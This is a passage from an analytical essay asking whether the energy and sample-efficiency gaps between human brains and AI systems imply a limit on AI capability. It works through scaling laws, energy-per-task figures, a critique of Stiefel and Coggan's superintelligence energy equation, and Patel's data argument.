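# Do the efficiency gaps between brains and AI show a limit to what AI can do?

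## What the gaps are, and how a gap could imply a limit

Human brains and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the same tasks, but they use very different amounts of energy and experience to do them. The best-known comparison is of power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. Training an AI system means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training run to date draws over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart built on data from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about as much power as five million brains use.

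The other comparison is between the number of words people encounter and the number AI systems are trained on. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn by predicting text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 10 million to 100 million words for a child in early development, and roughly 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models. Adults have encountered more words than children, but still far fewer than the models. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of 350 million words by college age. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for the newest models. The ratio runs from about ten thousand to about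 a million, depending on which ends of these ranges one compares, and its size on a fair comparison is disputed.

Some people conclude from these numbers that AI cannot reach a certain level of ability, or that it lacks something brains have. Others think the numbers show almost nothing about limits, and still others take them as a sign of how much better AI could become.

### Three kinds of efficiency

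An efficiency gap is the ratio between the amounts of a resource that an AI system and a brain use to reach the same level of performance. Energy efficiency is the useful work done per unit of energy. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs to reach that level. The three can change independently. A better chip raises energy efficiency but doesn't change how much data a system needs, while a training method that goes over the same text many times may need less data but more arithmetic.

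Some popular comparisons do not meet the "same level of performance" condition. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts the brain's power at less than a millionth of the largest supercomputer's, but adds that the supercomputer does not yet approximate human intelligence. The ratio therefore compares two power ratings without a shared task. Comparisons with data centers, the buildings that house AI chips, have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest has about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity, equal to the power of some fifty million brains. But capacity is the most power a site can draw, and one site may serve many users and run many jobs at once.

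Compute efficiency is the hardest of the three to estimate for a brain, because nobody knows what should count as one operation. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, counted each signal crossing a synapse as an operation and estimated 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion operations per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion. The highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest, and by the lower estimates some existing AI chips already match the brain.

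Even the brain's 20-watt figure depends on what is counted. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, attributed only 0.2 watts to computation in the cortex, and over twenty times as much to long-distance communication between neurons. Comparing a chip's whole power draw with the 0.2 watts for computation alone, instead of the 20, makes the gap a hundred times wider.

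### Training a system and running it

A language model uses energy in two phases. Developers train it once, at great cost, and then run it each time someone asks it for something. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training runs at around 10^26 operations and a chatbot reply at around 10^14, a trillion times fewer. A reply to a 100-word message from a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 108 seconds. So a person who needs more than two minutes to write an equally good answer has spent more brain energy on it than the machine did. (AI agents, which work through long tasks with much more intermediate reasoning, use substantially more than a free chatbot.)

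Multiplying the brain's power use by time in this way is fair because that power use hardly varies. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports a review by neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only about 5 percent more energy than rest.

Olin-Ammentorp made a similar calculation per word. At 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules for each word it utters, and twelve language models running on ordinary Nvidia chips used less than that. Unlike a brain, the chips are this efficient only when they process many requests together, because the requests then share the energy used to move the model's contents through memory.

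A 20-watt brain consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years of growing up. A 100-megawatt training run lasting three months would consume about 219,000 megawatt-hours, or some 60,000 times as much. That gap is huge, but it is about eighty times smaller than the five-million-fold gap in power, because the brain takes eighty times as long. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) compares the gigawatt-hours of a training run with a brain's daily consumption of under one kilowatt-hour and finds a millionfold difference, which Popescu-Belis thinks would remain after allowing for training time. Over twenty years of growing up it would not, because a millionfold difference would require the run to use 3,500 gigawatt-hours, enough to power a 100-megawatt site for four years. Olin-Ammentorp counted the whole body's 100 watts instead of the brain's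 20 and found that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards.

Which phase matters depends on the question. A person's education benefits one person, whereas a company can copy a trained model and, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out, spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. However, Ostrovsky notes that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

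### From a gap to a ceiling

A capability ceiling is a level of performance that a kind of system cannot exceed. An absolute ceiling holds no matter how many resources the system is given. A conditional ceiling depends on the resources people can actually obtain, so it moves when the supply or the technology changes.

Arguments about energy can only establish a conditional limit. Perhaps the boldest is in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, where Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that superintelligence, meaning a machine significantly more intelligent than people, would need far more power than an industrial nation can generate. But they think it is impossible only with present semiconductor technology, not in principle.

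Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. Landauer's limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. This is a limit on efficiency, and it limits ability only when the energy supply is finite. Brains are more efficient than today's machines but still far from the physical limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* places the brain about six orders of magnitude short of Landauer's limit, and Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron uses 10^8 times the minimum energy that physics allows.

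To get from a gap to a ceiling, an argument needs something like these steps:

1. To reach a given level of performance, an AI system needs g times as much of some resource as a brain does.
2. The obtainable supply of that resource has an upper bound.
3. Ability depends on the resource: higher levels take more of it, and nothing else can stand in for it.
4. So AI stops below some level.

Let r(X) be the amount of the resource that a brain, or a group of brains, would need to perform at level X, and let R be the most that anyone can obtain. An AI system reaches X only if g × r(X) is no greater than R, so a large g doesn't by itself put X out of reach. The United States had about 1.2 terawatts of generating capacity in early 2022, a figure that Stiefel and Coggan use, and a 100-megawatt training run draws about one twelve-thousandth of that. An argument that the ceiling is near present abilities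 must show either that g is much larger than the power figures suggest or that r(X) rises steeply with X. It must also assume that g stays constant for as long as the ceiling is supposed to last.

Those who think energy limits what AI can do accept every step of the argument, with electricity as the resource, and rest most of their case on a very large g. Those who think AI is missing an ingredient focus more on data. They accept the gap and the dependence, and they think the bound applies in new or rare situations, where examples are scarce however much text a company collects. A third group regards the gap as almost no evidence of a limit. They grant that AI uses more of the resource but deny that ability depends on it in the way the argument needs, because a slow learner can still become good and a developer can often make up for a scarce resource with a plentiful one. A fourth group accepts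 the gap but rejects the assumption that it will last, because they think the brain shows that a smaller g is possible.

### Learning speed and final level

A slow learner can end up ahead of a fast one if its error rate levels off at a lower value. Suppose learner A's error rate after n examples is 0.10 + 1/√n, and learner B's is 0.05 + 10/√n. The constant is the error that remains however long the learner studies, and the other term shrinks toward zero with practice. A learns much faster, but B eventually makes fewer errors.

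| Error rate to reach | Examples A needs | Examples B needs | B's need as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | about 4,400 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 400 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 0.11 | 10,000 | about 27,800 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | never reaches it | 40,000 | none |

The curves cross at 32,400 examples, where both learners have an error rate of about 10.6 percent. Beyond that point, B always has the lower error rate. Someone who compared the two at an error rate of 20 percent would measure a 44-fold gap in sample efficiency in the other learner's favor, and might well choose the learner that does worse with more data.

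With the same numbers, the bet would be right if only 10,000 examples existed, because B would stop at 0.15 while A got down to 0.11. B would then have a conditional ceiling at 0.15, caused by its poor sample efficiency, and an absolute one at 0.05, unrelated to efficiency. I chose the constants to make the point, and slow learners have no general tendency to end up ahead. If B's floor were 0.15 instead, it would never catch up. The example shows that measuring a learner's speed at one level doesn't tell us its floor.

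The ratio also changes from row to row, which makes it doubtful that there is a single sample efficiency gap. Something similar happens with real learners. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with input in children and in models. Children learned more from each additional unit of language than from the one before, while the models showed constant proportional returns, even when trained on speech addressed to children. So for early vocabulary, at least, no single ratio describes the gap.

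### The scaling law

For language models there is a measured counterpart to the two invented curves. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the added loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these added losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

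*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted an influential version of the law to 240 training results recovered from a published chart. The fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is about 0.082, the data penalty about 0.075 and the total loss 1.97. Doubling the data removes about 22 percent of the data penalty. The individual constants are uncertain, and the standard error on B, for example, is 1,293.

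A gap in sample efficiency is a difference in B, β or both. If a learner needed ten thousand times less data than the model at every level of performance, its curve would have the same β and a B about 29 times smaller. If the learner had a larger β, its advantage would keep growing as it and the model improved. Compute efficiency involves both penalties, since a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The formula doesn't include energy, but joules per operation determine how large an N and D a given electricity supply can support, and so how far along the curve a developer can go.

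The law can also be used to estimate how much of the data gap bigger models could close. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation optimally between N and D, α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. If N then grows without limit, the size penalty vanishes, and the data penalty can rise by a factor of 1 + β/α without increasing the original loss. The data can therefore shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 7 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same argument with the older constants, gets roughly 10, and infers that people must be on a different curve. The inference is reasonable for models of this family trained in this way, although extending the fit to infinite size is a long extrapolation from models of up to about 16 billion parameters.

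An absolute ceiling would have to be in E. Part of E reflects the text itself, because even a perfect predictor cannot know what word a writer will choose next. A fit cannot separate that part from anything this family of models could never learn at any size, and no ratio of watts or words helps to separate them either. L measures prediction, so a claim about ability must also link loss to performance on the tasks people care about.

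### How long it takes to offset a gap

If g can fall and supply can grow, the natural question is how fast. Suppose the resources that developers put into a system grow r-fold a year, and efficiency improves e-fold a year. After t years the two together have multiplied what the system can do by (r × e)^t. They offset a gap of g when that product equals g, which gives

t = ln g / (ln r + ln e)

If the gap is 1,000-fold, and resources grow 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, then closing it takes t = ln 1,000 / ln 12, or about 2.8 years. A million-fold gap takes only twice as long, about 5.6 years, because t grows with the logarithm of the gap. This is why an extra factor of ten in the gap hardly troubles people who expect rapid growth to continue.

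Growth rates matter more than the size of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power used to train frontier models has doubled every year, and the energy efficiency of AI hardware has risen by roughly 40 percent a year. At those rates combined, making up the thousandfold gap would take 6.7 years, even without better algorithms. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, but that figure already includes the gains from better chips, so multiplying it by the efficiency gains would count them twice.

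Offsetting a gap is also different from closing it, because resource growth compensates for the inefficiency without reducing it. In the first illustration, the system would still be about 47 times less efficient than a brain when the gap is offset after 2.8 years. Efficiency gains alone would need 6.3 years to close the gap. If resources reached their bound after two years, having grown 16-fold, continued efficiency gains would offset the rest of the gap after about 3.8 years in total instead of 2.8. The bound would therefore delay the offset in that case, and would prevent it only if efficiency stopped improving too.

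## The view that energy use sets a ceiling

Stiefel and Coggan make the most detailed case that electricity will keep AI below some level of ability. They begin by arguing that intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations, so a machine, whatever its design, can equal a person only by carrying out computations of the same complexity in the same time. Similarly, an ox and a car must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

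If that is right, the power an AI system needs depends on how much computing a brain does and how much energy a chip uses to do the same. Chips use more energy for well-understood reasons. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that a brain uses energy only where it needs to, and that its synapses both store and process information. An ordinary chip keeps its memory apart from its processor, and moving data between the two can take a substantial share of the energy.

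Stiefel and Coggan think no clever program will match human intelligence with much less computation. By their standard, a program would have to match the highest human abilities, including the ability to act on its own and adapt. Equaling people at finding a way through a maze, or at writing text, would not be enough.

### The equation

They put the argument into an equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

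E_ASI is the power that an artificial superintelligence would need. E_brain is the power of one human brain, taken to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, estimated at 2.7×10^13. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system must surpass, and s is the factor by which it must do so.

Their main estimate sets G at 8 billion, the world's population in 2022, and s at 3. This gives 7.8×10^24 watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. If the system has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the estimate falls to 9.7×10^14 watts, still about 800 times US generating capacity (1.2×10^12 watts). Stiefel and Coggan think any reasonable assumptions would lead to the same conclusion.

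### Where f comes from

Nearly all of that total comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The derivation has four steps:

1. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. It ran about 30,000 times slower than nature.
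2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same slow pace would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives the ratio of efficiencies, printed as 9×10^8.
4. Running at the brain's own speed would take 30,000 times as much power, which brings f to 2.7×10^13.

Step 3 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3×10^8, a quarter of the printed number, and the corrected f is about 6.8×10^12. The error does not change the conclusion, because a one-brain system would still need 200 times US capacity.

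A more serious problem is that the brain's efficiency has no effect on the answer. To get f, Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by 12 watts, and the equation then multiplies f by 12 watts. A correct calculation would give the same E_ASI if brains ran on 1 watt or on 1,000. The equation estimates the power needed to run the Blue Brain simulation in real time for some number of brains, so the argument depends on whether an intelligent machine has to do what that simulation does.

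A count of operations suggests that the efficiency gap does not show a limit to what AI can do. Stiefel and Coggan give the simulation's computing rate as 1,460 trillion operations per second. Over eight hours, and scaled up to a human brain, that comes to about 4×10^23 operations for one second of thought. Olin-Ammentorp's estimates imply that 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, so the simulation uses roughly a billion operations per signal. Chips also use more energy per operation than synapses do, but by these figures that adds a factor of only several hundred to several thousand.

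Stiefel and Coggan would object that a synaptic signal involves much more than one operation. They call their estimate a lower bound because their simulation leaves out many processes inside cells that may carry information. Some of those processes may matter, but simulating a device in physical detail generally takes far more computation than the device performs. For example, modelling the currents in every transistor of a pocket calculator would take an enormous number of operations for each sum, far more than the arithmetic itself requires.

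They concede part of this. A machine that reproduced what neurons do, without the precise biology, might be a thousand times cheaper, but they think this would only reduce the energy problem and not solve it. For one brain, their own numbers show otherwise:

| Assumptions | Power needed (watts) | Multiple of US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion brains, printed f | 7.8×10^24 | 6.5 trillion |
| One brain, printed f | 9.7×10^14 | 810 |
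| One brain, corrected f | 2.4×10^14 | 200 |
| One brain, printed f, thousandfold saving | 9.7×10^11 | 0.8 |
| One brain, corrected f, thousandfold saving | 2.4×10^11 | 0.2 |

A machine that needs a fifth of the country's generating capacity is hardly practical, but its power demand is no longer orders of magnitude more than the country can supply.

### Surpassing one person or eight billion

The choice of G matters almost as much as that of f. With G at 8 billion and s at 3, even a machine exactly as efficient as a brain would need 288 gigawatts, about a quarter of US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan chose 8 billion because people achieve most things in groups, but a system could meet their definition of superintelligence without equalling the whole species. Their equation also multiplies as if ten people working together produced ten times what one does, though they accept that this is not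 so. Eight billion brains repeat much of the same work, such as learning to walk and talk, which a machine would not have to do eight billion times.

The value of s comes from chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Stiefel and Coggan expect a superintelligence to surpass people roughly as much as people surpass great apes, so they multiply by three. This comparison counts against a ceiling, because if a brain three times as large was enough to separate people from chimpanzees, large gains in ability can come from modest increases in resources.

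### Whether simplified neurons are enough

Suppose a system has to surpass one person by the factor of three, and a developer can give it 1 gigawatt, roughly the computing capacity of the largest data center today. Under the equation, f can then be at most 10^9 / (12 × 3), or about 3×10^7. The corrected f is about 240,000 times higher than this limit. The most direct way to lower it is to use much simpler neurons than those in the simulation.

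Stiefel and Coggan wrote that highly simplified neurons with highly simplified synapses "will certainly not suffice". Language models are made of such units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. According to Ostrovsky's figures, a chatbot reply takes around 10^14 operations, and the Blue Brain method would need about four billion times as many for one second of human thought.

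AI results since 2023 show that equal performance does not always require equal computation, at least as Stiefel and Coggan measure computation. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers several freely downloadable models that score above 80 percent on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students. Software engineers now give whole tasks to agents that plan, write code, run it, read the results and try again. These systems do work that takes people years to learn, with far less computation than the simulation used.

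They could still say that mathematics and programming are formal domains like chess, where they accept that machines are superhuman. In 2023 they thought that even building a footpath took more computational performance than any AI system had, and success at mathematics does not refute that. But once a shortcut has worked in several demanding fields, no general law rules one out for physical work. Anyone claiming a limit would have to show, for each task, that the detail inside real neurons is necessary.

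### The 2026 restatement

Coggan and six co-authors repeated the argument in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a paper mainly about what engineers could learn from neuroscience. They cite the equation as showing that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They offer no new calculation, and their benchmark is still the Blue Brain simulation, although the project has since closed. They are more cautious about the brain's own efficiency, which they say may not be known exactly until someone defines a biological unit of computation, which they call the BioFlop.

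They argue on energy grounds alone that the progress envisioned in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, is "very likely physically impossible" with current chip architectures. The scenario's superintelligence, Agent-4, is a trained neural network, but the equation gives only the energy needed to mimic a brain. To rule out Agent-4, they would need an estimate of how much power a network of that ability would use.

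### Energy per task

A better way to find the energy gap is to compare people and AI systems on the same work. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy used to run AI and adjusts them so that they all cover the chips, the rest of the server, and overheads such as cooling. Unadjusted estimates for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of a hundred, largely because researchers count different things. Google's figure for a typical request, for example, is 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 counting only the active chips. Once Bahi had matched the equipment and the kind of system, five independent estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer agreed to within a factor of 1.8.

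The last two columns of this table show how long the energy in Bahi's figures would run a 20-watt brain or a whole body at 100 watts.

| Task | Energy in watt-hours (range) | Brain time | Whole-body time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
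| One developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

A person who takes longer than the time shown uses more energy than the machine. The machine usually uses less energy for short answers. The answers in Bahi's category are a few hundred words long, and few people could write that much in a minute.

The 2026 restatement also claims that running ChatGPT 3.5 costs about $700,000 a day in energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 7 gigawatt-hours. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, which would mean 7 watt-hours per message, about twenty times Bahi's figure for an ordinary answer. The $700,000 either covers much more than energy or is wrong.

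Typical figures can also understate total energy use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) models a large range of requests and finds a median of 0.297 watt-hours but a mean of 0.797, because a minority of requests use far more than the rest. The median is a fair description of an everyday question, but the total for a company or a country is the mean multiplied by the number of requests.

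The comparison is closer for agents, but the evidence is thin. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, a coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and about 96 percent of the tokens came from the agent rereading its earlier work. He estimated that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330 because no AI company publishes the energy its best models use per token. That is 3 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as six brains use. Whether the agent was less efficient than a person depends on how long the person would have taken to do the same work. The agent used about twice as much energy as the person's brain would have if a prompt replaced four hours of work, and about half as much if it replaced two full working days.

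The mathematics contest lets us compare brains and models at a known level of performance. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, so a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours. That is 4 watt-hours per correct answer for a contestant who solves every problem and 12 for one who solves five. Among open models that score above 80 percent, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* reports between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Those figures cover only the graphics chips, and Bahi's conversion factor for the rest of the equipment would raise the range to between 2.6 and 86. The most efficient of these models are about as efficient as a very good student, and the least efficient use about twenty times as much energy.

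Some comparisons favor machines by much more. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* estimates that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page than human writers. Emissions depend on how a country generates its electricity and how much of a writer's life is counted, so these ratios don't measure the energy used for thinking. The paper also acknowledges that it leaves out the extra demand that cheap text may create.

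The gap is nowhere near a million on any of these tasks, let alone 10^12. But Olin-Ammentorp gives reasons why it could be much larger for a robot working alone than for a chatbot. The brain's synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest AI chip he surveyed, and a lone robot cannot save energy by processing many requests together.

### What it takes to "train a human"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, when an interviewer asked about ChatGPT's electricity use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he answered (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He cited twenty years of life and food, as well as the evolution and learning of the 100 billion people who led to anyone alive today. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a trained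 model and a person each use to answer a question, and said AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure.

The figures above support him for short answers. His remark about upbringing is weaker if one compares one model with one person. A person using 100 watts consumes about 17.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants 7 Trillion* put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 50 gigawatt-hours, nearly 3,000 times as much.

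The comparison changes when the energy used to develop the model and the brain is spread over the work each does. The earlier example of a 100-megawatt, three-month training run would use 219,000 megawatt-hours. Spread over a year of a billion messages a day, this adds 0.6 watt-hours to each message. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development. If energy use is proportional to spending, development takes over 2.4 watt-hours per message, and adding the energy to run the model brings the total to about 2.7. A human brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Spread over 80,000 hours of working life, this adds 0.7 watt-hours to each minute of work, on top of the 0.3 that the brain uses in that minute. The person and the model then use the same amount of energy when the answer takes the person a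 little under three minutes. Heavier use of the model shortens that time, and replacing it quickly with a newer model lengthens it.

Counting the energy used by everyone's ancestors does not help either side. The people who worked out science "to produce you" also wrote the text that language models learn from, so their energy counts toward both totals.

Altman's critics mostly raised other objections. *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see technology equated with human beings. That is a moral objection, which measuring energy use can't settle. It also has a practical side, because people eat whether or not they answer a question. Handing the question to a machine therefore adds to total energy use, even when the machine is more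 efficient. This increase matters more than the efficiency ratio to someone worried about climate change, but it has little bearing on how capable AI can become.

### What a large gap would cost

Even a gap much larger than those in the table need not make a system too expensive to run. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 times a brain's power to work at a person's level and speed. It draws 20 kilowatts, and at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs $2 an hour. The cost rises in proportion to the gap:

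| Power relative to a brain | Power drawn | Electricity cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kilowatts | $0.20 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $2 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kilowatts | $20 |
| 100,000 times | 2 megawatts | $200 |

If AI used ten thousand times as much energy as a brain, its electricity would still cost less per hour than many professionals earn. With Stiefel and Coggan's corrected f, the electricity for one brain's worth of thinking would cost about $8 billion an hour, so AI can be a viable business only if that f is far too high. Ostrovsky notes that electricity costs little compared with the chips, which is one reason companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

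### Electricity supply as a conditional limit

Low prices don't help if there isn't enough electricity to buy. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centers of all kinds will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 64.5 gigawatts. Servers optimized for AI account for 31 percent of that, or about 20 gigawatts, as much as a billion brains use. Ostrovsky puts AI computing at tens of gigawatts worldwide, and thinks US data centers could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. By comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

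A supply of this size limits how many systems can run at once. If each needed 20 kilowatts, 100 gigawatts would support five million of them, a large workforce but far smaller than the billions of people who work. Bahi's scenarios suggest a similar limit for present-day agents. If a billion people each sent twenty chatbot messages and delegated ten agent tasks a day, this would take about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centers use now. Bahi calls electricity a binding constraint on AI. This is plausible as a claim about how fast AI can spread, but it doesn't imply that any one system must be less able than a person.

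Energy supply could also limit what AI can do if each improvement took much more energy than the one before. This is a better argument for a ceiling than the equation, because it does not depend on any comparison with brains. Astral Codex Ten multiplied training energy by 30 for each new GPT generation and got 45,000 gigawatt-hours for GPT-6 and 1.3 million for GPT-7. Over a six-month run, GPT-6 would need about 10 gigawatts and GPT-7 about 300, a quarter of US generating capacity. The largest known training run so far draws little more than 0.1 gigawatts. Ostrovsky thinks a run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant can generate only about 7, so developers might have to train one model across several linked data centers.

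How hard the limit is depends on how quickly the electricity supply can grow. Ostrovsky expects the United States to keep up, and mentions that xAI, the developer of Grok, got a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The grid could free up 76 gigawatts of existing capacity if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down when demand peaks, though Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Bahi collects two forecasts of the electricity all data centers will use in 2030. The International Energy Agency predicts 945 terawatt-hours and Gartner more than 1,200, or average loads of about 108 and 137 gigawatts. Both imply substantial growth, but much slower than a doubling every year.

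AI's power use cannot keep doubling every year for long. Starting from 20 gigawatts, it would match the entire US generating capacity of 2022 in about six years. Before then, either power plant construction would have to speed up enormously or growth in AI's power use would have to slow. If growth slowed, further progress would depend more on getting better results from each kilowatt-hour.

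## The view that poor sample efficiency shows a missing ingredient

Several writers think the gap in data is better evidence about AI's limits than the gap in energy. Companies can build more power plants, but they can't always get more training examples, because some skills leave few records and nobody can collect data on a situation that hasn't arisen yet. These writers believe people have a way of learning from very little that present AI methods lack. They expect AI either to stall or to do well only at the kinds of work it has trained on until someone finds that way of learning.

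### Patel's data black hole

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, makes the fullest case for this view in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, and by that standard he doubts AI has become much more intelligent in the last few years. He thinks it has improved mainly because companies have given it more and better data.

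Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Ten trillion tokens, the low end of his range for frontier models, is about 50,000 times as much. He thinks neither sensory experience nor evolution can make up the difference.

Patel also argues that models need far too much data for each new skill they learn after pretraining. Companies teach many of these skills by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which he describes as a way of manufacturing data. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which answers are right, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, whereas a model attempts each one hundreds or thousands of times.

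This works only if the model already has some chance of success. Suppose it solves a problem once in every 100 attempts. In 300 attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is 0.03 percent. Companies improve the odds by paying experts to demonstrate the work. Patel points to job advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and says the firms supplying such data earn billions of dollars a year.

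One could reply that pretraining only gives a model what evolution and childhood give a person, so the trillions of tokens shouldn't count in the comparison. Patel answers that a pretrained model apparently needs a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. But companies may buy much more data than a model needs. If a slightly better model earns a lot more money, it makes sense to hire the three-hundredth expert even when the first thirty taught most of the skill. Similarly, companies use trillions of tokens of web text partly because it is cheap.

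Patel finds more evidence in how quickly competitors catch up. Models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about four months. He thinks this is because a competitor can collect data by querying a private model, but can't copy its developer's training techniques that way. Patel and Han (2026) tested the importance of data more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more so.

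That supports Patel's view of where progress came from, at least at small scale. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than a recent frontier run. They also measured compute efficiency, which can improve without any change in how much data a model needs.

### Why a bigger model would not close the gap

Patel uses the scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to argue that a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would still not learn as quickly as a person. Larger models do learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model.

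He starts from a model whose developer has split a fixed budget optimally between parameters and tokens. On that budget, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens, which lowers the size penalty by about α percent and raises the data penalty by about β percent. At the optimal split these two changes cancel, so α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus.) If the model then grows without limit, the data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) at the same loss.

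The factor depends only on the two exponents. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the original law to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 7.1. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for a different collection of web text, also gives 7.1.

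Most of the saving comes well before the model is infinitely large. With the corrected exponents, a model that starts at the best split of its budget can save this much data at the same loss:

| Parameters multiplied by | Data divided by | Training operations multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| No limit | 7.1 | No limit |

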